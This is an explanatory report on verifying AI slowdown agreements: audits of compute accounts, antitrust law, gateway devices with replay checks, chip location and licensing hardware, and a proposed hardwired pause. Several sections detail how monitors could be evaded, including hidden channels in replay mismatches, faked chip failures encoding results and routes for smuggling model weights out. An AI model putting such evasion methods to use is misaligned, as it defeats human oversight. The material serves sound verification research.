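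This does not show that a fixed cap on research is the best policy. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project, makes a strong argument against it, which is that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although delay would be more valuable later. In principle the group prefers limits based on risk assessments, but it worries that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the assessments to punish companies it disliked. Limits on compute shares are cruder but harder to manipulate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They still want governments to develop verification now, because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without preparation.

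### Cheating and the six per cent error

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to distort its published compute shares when nothing depends on them. But if research were capped at 20 per cent of compute, a company could make room for more research by recording some of it as something else, and its competitors would have the same incentive.

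Dean and Larsen list seven kinds of attack on the accounts. A company could keep work out of the log, mislabel it or have it done on somebody else's computers. The last two particularly worry them because neither requires an explicit lie. A manager under pressure to reach a target might gradually take a more generous view of what counts as safety research, or buy training data from a supplier without asking how much computing went into it. They therefore want companies to state explicitly that they are not doing these things. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies among staff that the leadership doesn't know about.

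Another weakness is that the company controls the log, as the host controlled the laboratories in FT-34. *How to pace the US frontier* includes several ways to strengthen an audit. Auditors could have access like that of privileged employees, and the government could punish false reports harshly and protect whistleblowers. Auditors could also use attestation and devices that record traffic between chips.

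Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is an estimate, and nobody has yet measured the error at a working AI company. If it means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported spending 20 per cent on capabilities research might really be spending 26 per cent. That is still far below 66 per cent, so the account could show that a large slowdown had taken place. It would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on training runs above a certain size, because 6 per cent for the company with 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could perform more than 10^25 FLOP in two months.

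### What counts as capabilities research

All these percentages depend on the distinction between safety and capabilities work, which nobody can draw precisely. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that many cases remain unclear.

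Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a workable definition. Cutting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, this should hold even if companies reframe their work to escape the definition, and the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would easily meet all three conditions, but they want a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety, and partly because public access to models spreads power and information about what AI can do. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research, since wrongly including harmless work does less damage than wrongly excluding work that speeds up progress. If the boundary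 proved too hard to police, they would consider counting safety research or product development as well.

A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's public model, then buy the data back. The account would show the compute used as customer traffic. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' conversations.

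The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would not require auditors to separate safety research from capabilities research. Companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to do capabilities research in the published part, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But it might also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the results less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent for published safety research and raise it if the arrangement worked. I find this more convincing than asking auditors to judge the purpose of every experiment, although someone would still have to decide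 which details a company may withhold.

### Compute thresholds in present law

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models deserve attention, but they consider each model separately. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards, while a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that present rules rely on developers' self-reporting, which is no substitute for outside verification.

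Developers also have some freedom in how they count their compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes, and they call for standards that are harder to game but don't discourage companies from reducing risks. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify several possible loopholes, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), using one model to train another, and spending more compute when a model answers questions. These loopholes have become more important as methods have changed. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely much more on later stages and on AI-generated data.

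An account of all compute would close some of these gaps. A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each add up to 10^26 FLOP, and the account would include them even if no single model came near the threshold. Frazier and Reddie (2025) object in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. An account of all compute would not answer this objection, but the objection applies less to pacing, which aims to slow the development of the most capable models.

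### What companies disclose now

No AI company appears to have agreed to publish an audited account of how it uses its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks no company is likely to do so alone, because disclosure is not in a company's competitive interest. But it notes that many have begun to share other information about risk with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The closest thing to an audited account so far is the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27 per cent. The outlet estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use.

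The match with Dean and Larsen's 66 per cent is less close than it looks, because Anthropic's figure is in dollars and includes safety research and everyday internal use of its models. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Still, the filing shows that a company will reveal roughly how it splits its compute when it wants investors' money, which supports Dean and Larsen's proposal to put the accounts in financial reports.

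### When a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law

If several companies could verify one another's accounts, they might agree to cut research together, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, which is a deal among competitors to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce.

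If the sole purpose of such an agreement is to restrict output, it is illegal *per se*, and courts will not consider its benefits. Holland & Knight think that even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. The wording and form of an agreement therefore affect its legal risk. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" is much riskier than a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

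Customers in Dean and Larsen's example get 51 per cent of compute under pacing instead of 21, which companies could cite in defence of an agreement. But the companies would be agreeing to develop better products more slowly, and the law also protects competition in innovation. A company that publishes its own account or caps its own research without consulting competitors is in a safer position, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, but it has no assurance that the others will follow.

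Government involvement can solve this problem, but only in certain forms. If Congress required every large developer to limit its research, the companies would not need an agreement. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the difficulty when he called for pacing in September 2026, and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

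Informal encouragement from officials would be a weak defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not followed the specific approval procedure set by Congress. A Justice Department promise not to sue would also not stop private parties from suing.

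## Devices that check what a data centre computes

Audits of a company's logs rely on courts that can punish false records. The United States and China could not rely on such courts to check each other's data centres. Neither government would want the other's inspectors to read the logs, which contain customers' conversations and details of how the models work. An inspector who only stood beside the servers would learn almost nothing about what they were computing. Researchers are therefore designing equipment that would let one party check another's data centre without seeing its secrets.

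### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four goals. Suppose states agreed to test every powerful model for its ability to help people build weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. A verifier would want to know that:

- declared uses are accurate, meaning that the models and outputs a state reports really came from the computations it reports;
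- declared uses comply with the rules, meaning here that the model passed the required test;
- declared data centres hide nothing, meaning that the reported work accounts for everything their chips did;
- no undeclared sites exist, whether secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A state could meet some of these goals and still cheat. For example, it could allow an honest test of its declared model while secretly training a more dangerous one in the same data centre.

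Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence. One is security features inside the chips. Two are devices outside the chips, namely network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. After 18 expert interviews and a literature review, they outlined a plausible answer to every problem they found. But they expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more research and testing.

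### The gateway device, step by step

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked out one of these methods in detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A secret computation is of little use if its results can't leave the building, so they propose putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, at a point where the company has already removed the encryption that protects traffic on the internet. An answer to a customer's question would pass through the system as follows.

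1. **Cleaning.** Networks send data in small packets, each with a header that holds technical details such as sequence numbers. The company could hide messages in header fields whose values are arbitrary, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. Neither side can choose these numbers. Each side's machine commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.
2. **Re-timing.** The company could also send a code through the gaps between packets. The device holds all packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
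3. **Hashing.** A processor computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends it to the verifier along a separate optical fibre. The contents themselves go only to the customer.
4. **Watching the watcher.** A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives. The company can recompute the hashes and confirm that the fibre carried nothing else. The verifier has splitters of its own, which it uses to check that the company did not alter the hashes on the way.
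5. **Storage.** The company keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to cost very little compared with the data centre itself.
6. **Challenge.** Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The company must then produce data that gives the same hashes.
7. **Replay.** The data goes into a secure facility, where computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. The facility can also check whether the work complied with the rules. The verifier learns the verdict but never sees the data.

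The gateway paper covers the first four steps in detail and leaves the replay facility to other work. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya (2026) proposes that each side bring computers it trusts to the facility. Both sets of computers, disconnected from any outside network, would repeat the calculation, and the parties would compare the results. Cankaya also mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the facility if the mathematics becomes practical enough.

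The design is attractive mainly because the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of chip manufacturing that concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, alter the chemistry of a few transistors in a way almost no test would reveal. An optical splitter contains no software or circuits, so there is much less to tamper with.

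### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't have to replay everything. If a company misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues consider a company that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. With 3,200 checks, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96 per cent. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

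| Share of records misreported | Checks | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 3,200 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 32,000 | 96% |

The number of random checks needed to detect misreporting depends on the fraction of traffic misreported and hardly at all on total traffic, so a large data centre needs hardly more checks than a small one. But random checks are poor at finding a single important message. If a company hides one false record among ten million, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it.

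The formula also assumes that a replay always tells a false record from a true one, which is harder than it sounds.

### Why a replay may not match

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random, so the same question can get different answers. This part of the variation is easy to handle because the randomness comes from a formula with a starting number, called a seed, and a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the choices.

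Rounding is a harder problem. Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, and the order of addition can depend on how many customers' requests they process together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and every later token depends on that choice.

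The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest company can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues report that Rinberg and co-workers measured how much could be hidden this way in 2025, on a medium-sized open model, using a replay method that shares the seed and wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 honest cases. The method left less than 0.5 per cent of the output's theoretical capacity to carry hidden information, or about 0.1 bits per token, compared with 17 bits if nobody checks.

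A tenth of a bit per token adds up quickly in a large data centre. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel could carry

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a company could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Without replay, it would take about 20 minutes. Cankaya and colleagues call this a worst case because it assumes that every chip runs at full capacity and that the company controls all the output. Even so, they consider this by far the largest leak in their design.

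It would be better to remove the variation. Work by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, and separate work by Cankaya showed in 2025 that many fast systems already give exactly the same output if the chips, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for one of its leading models that gives the same result however many requests a chip handles at once, reportedly with little loss of speed. The method is therefore not limited to laboratory demonstrations. If companies had to record their seeds, software versions and groupings of requests, a verifier could rerun the work on identical chips, or on software that imitates them, and demand an exact match.

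I think this is the most encouraging technical result in the area, because with an exact match the two governments wouldn't have to argue over how much error is suspicious. But the verifier would need either the same kind of chip the company uses or a very accurate imitation of it.

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest having the gateway help choose each token. The data centre would send it the scores of about 50 likely tokens, and the gateway would add just enough noise to hide the rounding differences, then pick one. They estimate that the exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds to generate a token.

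These results concern inference. Rerunning a whole training run would be far too expensive, so a verifier would repeat only parts of it. Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to develop tests for code and data designed to cheat these partial checks.

### Results that fit in a few bits

The gateway makes it harder to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it does not prevent the computation. Some results are very short, so they may still get out.

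For example, a company could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and encode a message in the point where the answer stopped. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's published account of training a model that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, each failure can carry about 13 bits, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in total. That is too little to copy a model, but a single faked failure could tell researchers outside which of 8,000 experimental settings had worked best.

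Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that other checks would have to deal with it, such as taps on the cables between the chips and accounts of how much work the chips did. Their device also does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, which could include instructions for the secret work.

The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave. Computers can leak information through radio waves, power lines and heat, and the company controls the building. Cankaya and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, since the verifier has to stop the company from communicating secretly with its own machines. They leave the physical monitoring this requires to others.

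### Measuring power and limiting connections

A cheaper method is to infer what the chips are doing from outside. Training a large model and answering customers' questions produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. In an early result, researchers used such data to identify the type of workload with about 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated. An uncooperative operator could add noise to disguise its jobs. Even without deception, a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate would mislabel 500 of every 10,000 jobs, far too many to support an accusation against another state.

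Baker and colleagues would use power measurements to estimate roughly how much computing took place. The verifier would compare this estimate with the amount that the declared jobs should have needed, and a large surplus would suggest hidden work. For this to succeed, engineers must first be able to predict how efficiently a particular job can run on particular chips and how much power it will draw.

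Inspectors could also make forbidden work physically difficult. Training a large model usually requires many racks of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a single rack can often answer customers' questions alone. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates it as practical to disconnect the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, or to limit how much data can pass through them. It rates replay as less certain, because verifiers may not be able to keep hidden channels below 1 per cent of traffic. It rates wiping the chips' memory to destroy any hidden, partly trained model as more doubtful still, because inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of the memory in a rack and can't be certain where all of it is.

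Cutting cables is much less precise than replay because it would also prevent legitimate training, but governments could use it before the more precise methods are ready.

### Who is building prototypes

Cankaya and colleagues have specified their gateway but not built it, and they say it still needs empirical testing. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion, more than 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at the higher speed, so the gap is probably not a fundamental obstacle.

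A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. A basic version would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one server for verification. The cost is trivial for an AI company, but it excludes the replay facility, the physical monitoring and the work of specialists who would try to defeat the system.

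The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system to check what a data centre computes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the system, which combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The replay uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs despite small variations. Other teams at the firm work on hashing packets, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. The start-up Lucid Computing has a research arm that tests verification methods and develops open standards for them.

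The field is small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August, describes its subjects as a small group of engineers. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reports on a workshop of about 40 people that the non-profit Future of Life Institute initiated to plan verification for AI treaties. Participants included staff of TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety.

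Amodo's co-founder Tom Milton discussed the technology on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 23 October 2026. David (in Somerville) (2026) recommended the interview that December in a survey of the field, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. David, who says he is not an expert, considers the tools unready for use, so a treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work, which would make a pause cheaper and perhaps easier for governments to accept.

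The clearest contribution by AI developers so far may be unintentional. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab both helped to make outputs reproducible, which could make replay much more reliable, but they probably did so because reproducible software is easier to debug. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could also volunteer their data centres for pilot projects, which would be more informative than another paper.

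### Sites that nobody has declared

A tap provides information only about the site where it is installed, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared sites from their design. Finding those sites would require satellite images, records of chip sales, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Supporters of Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which countries would regulate their own companies and check on one another's, think the problem is manageable. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They also argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects.

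These are advocates' estimates, and the remaining 1 per cent is not negligible. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated computing power alone would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents. A project of that size would probably fall behind the largest companies if they were still training at full speed, but if an agreement had stopped them, the project might not need to move very fast to overtake them.

### Limits on research ideas

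A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be the hardest rule to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, eight chips could do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

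Compute monitoring makes secret AI research harder because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important techniques only show their full value at large scale. A secret research team would therefore have to run larger tests, which are easier to detect, or accept not knowing which of its ideas work at large scale.

For the rest, Scher relies mostly on people. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on them. His 28 measures include rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American financial regulator's programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, or inspect any suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives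 states the right to demand short-notice inspections, but no state has ever used it.

Inside declared companies, an AI system could read all the code and report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody could trick it.

Scher works at MIRI, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Some of these measures would be extreme in any other field of science, and he admits that some may prove undesirable. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative.

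The balance could change as AI systems do more of the research. Governments could monitor an AI system's work much more closely than a person's without raising the same legal and moral objections. If the system ran in a declared data centre, a verifier could check its inputs and outputs for forbidden research. But anyone with a copy of a capable model could run it elsewhere, and a model small enough for consumer hardware would be harder to find than a human researcher.

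## Chips that report their location or limit their use

A monitor on a data centre's cables can't track chips after they are moved to another building. Some engineers and lawmakers therefore want chips to report their location, or to stop working unless their licence is renewed. Location reporting is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, mainly because of smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how traders get round the restrictions. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

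### Locating a chip by signal delay

The check relies on attestation, which many recent AI chips already support. A server at a known location asks the chip for a signed reply and times the exchange. The signal has to cover the distance twice and can't travel faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, each leg took 5 milliseconds on average, and the chip is at most

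5 ms × 300 km per ms = 1,500 km away at the speed of light, or

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km away by optical fibre, in which light travels about a third more slowly.

A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since someone cheating might use a radio link. For a server in Singapore, a circle with a radius of 1,500 km includes most of Malaysia but none of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

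The chip's owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. Even without deliberate delay, a chip can look too far away because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

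In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate delay checks as highly effective and not invasive, although export officials don't yet use them. Their main weakness is that a chip can't respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, and investigators have found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. By the time a missing response looks suspicious, the chip may already be in China. Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks to decide where to send inspectors or request live video.

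Smugglers can deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to prosecutors, the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A location check would have worked better than a visit here, because a replica has no private key and can't sign anything.

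### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), that version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules. The later text appears stricter. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips or to monitor inventories of them. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill. The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

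Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, belonged to an industry group that called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the company has assured customers its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. But Nvidia has built tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which began as an optional tool for data-centre operators. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the software infers a chip's location from attestation data and network delays.

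Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. Its chief executive was about to face questions in Congress about chips that had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

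Tracking chips now looks feasible when the operator cooperates, but smugglers can leave the software off. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. To find smuggled chips, the authorities would need a list of the chips that should be reporting, and someone would have to look for those that aren't.

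Some people object to any such system as surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to critics who called the chip rules in Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia". The objection is weak against a location check alone, which reveals roughly where an expensive data-centre chip is but nothing about its work, and stronger against the software that companies may actually use. According to Nvidia's technical description of Fleet Intelligence, the program also collects data on the processors, their connections and the network to help owners find faults. Similar data can reveal what kind of job a data centre is running. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring only the signed reply and its timing.

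### Metering and usage licences

A licensing system would limit how much a chip can compute. In a typical design, a regulator signs a digital licence that allows a chip a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature using a public key in its permanent memory, then counts down the operations as it performs them. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new licence arrives.

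A chip running at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second performs about 10^21 in a month. Monthly licences for 10,000 such chips would therefore allow 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. But a simple counter doesn't distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions, so a company with a large allowance for serving customers could use it for training.

Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. One, by the engineer James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and shuts it off if the block's own allowance reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no sealed casing protects them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave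 enough room for defences against attacks such as disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

Another design, called FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. This processor monitors all the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, so it could enforce more detailed rules than a cap on operations. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Engineers can concentrate their defences on one enclosure, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

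The cheapest approach would use the performance counters that an H100 already has, which record operations, memory use and power. Engineers would add logic that slows the chip to, say, 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest owner, because the counters exist for debugging and the chip's firmware, or built-in software, can access them. He would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and the sealed processor for international agreements.

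All three designs could create new security holes. If a chip stops when its licence expires, a hacker could shut down a data centre by blocking renewals, and a thief with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. Ansari is less worried about physical attacks on individual chips. A government laboratory could cut open a chip and rewire it but could hardly do so thousands of times. It would do more damage by planting a backdoor at the factory, because every chip would then contain it. He concludes that the hardware needn't be impossible to break as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as it does with the seals used in nuclear inspections.

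Countries that buy chips have another reason to object. If American officials could switch off another country's data centres, they could use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no comparable power over reactors. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve the licences, but nobody has worked out the details. Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the development of the rival's chip industry.

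### Which tools are ready

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates how close each is to use. Some appear more than once because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records; classifying jobs when operators cooperate; power readings; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud customers; export controls; reporting rules |
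| Near-term | Classifying jobs when operators resist; customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registers | Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Limits on the size of clusters; controls on chip factories and their equipment |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering | Attestation of workloads; attestation that resists governments; proof of how a model was trained; claims from a guarantee processor | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences built into hardware |
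| Speculative | | Approval of training runs by several governments' keys | Limits on communication built into chips |

His main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Domestic regulators can start with cloud companies' records and identity checks, but rival governments would want on-chip metering and proof of training, and neither exists in a form they could rely on. Physical inspection is an exception, since it suits treaties well and inspectors could start now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

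Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started at the end of 2026, enough would be in use sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. But the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, because governments can impose a new design only on factories they can influence. That influence could fade by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, or by about 2036 on his optimistic ones.

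Distributed training, which splits the work among distant sites, could weaken the controls sooner. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project's sites needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, which left little traffic for a monitor to notice. These models are far smaller than those of the leading companies, and nobody knows whether distributed training can keep up with the most advanced models.

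### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a simpler use of hardware, a "hardwired pause" in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing AI models, but nobody would train more powerful ones for perhaps ten years. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained the plan to Nautilus. With the economist Barry Eichengreen, they defended it in an article published in Mint and, in Spanish, as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

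The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing. Halting production matters because a ban on training alone would let the stock of chips keep growing. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out, a country that secretly resumed training would then catch up with the paused frontier sooner.

The main argument that the pause is enforceable is that few companies can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and it gets their mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China can build the next-best type of machine but still needs foreign components. Existing chips are expensive enough to leave records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions, which would help inspectors find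 them.

Fithian also argues that cheating would have to happen on an enormous scale. He estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. A cheater would have to divert that many chips from paying customers while pretending the chips were still serving them. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

These arguments work better for new chips than for those already installed. Until the older chips wear out or their owners retire them, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was training on them, and Fithian admits that the tools for this are still in development. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

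They also take encouragement from the history of nuclear weapons. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it credits American military protection more than the treaty for stopping others. But whatever the cause, the bomb has spread to only four more countries in more than half a century, which is slow enough to suggest that a ten-year pause might hold.

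### Whether an inference-only chip can be built and sold

An inference-only chip has to be bad at training, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that people could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort, and cites someone who did it with Amazon's Inferentia. It estimates that suitable inference-only chips are one to four years away.

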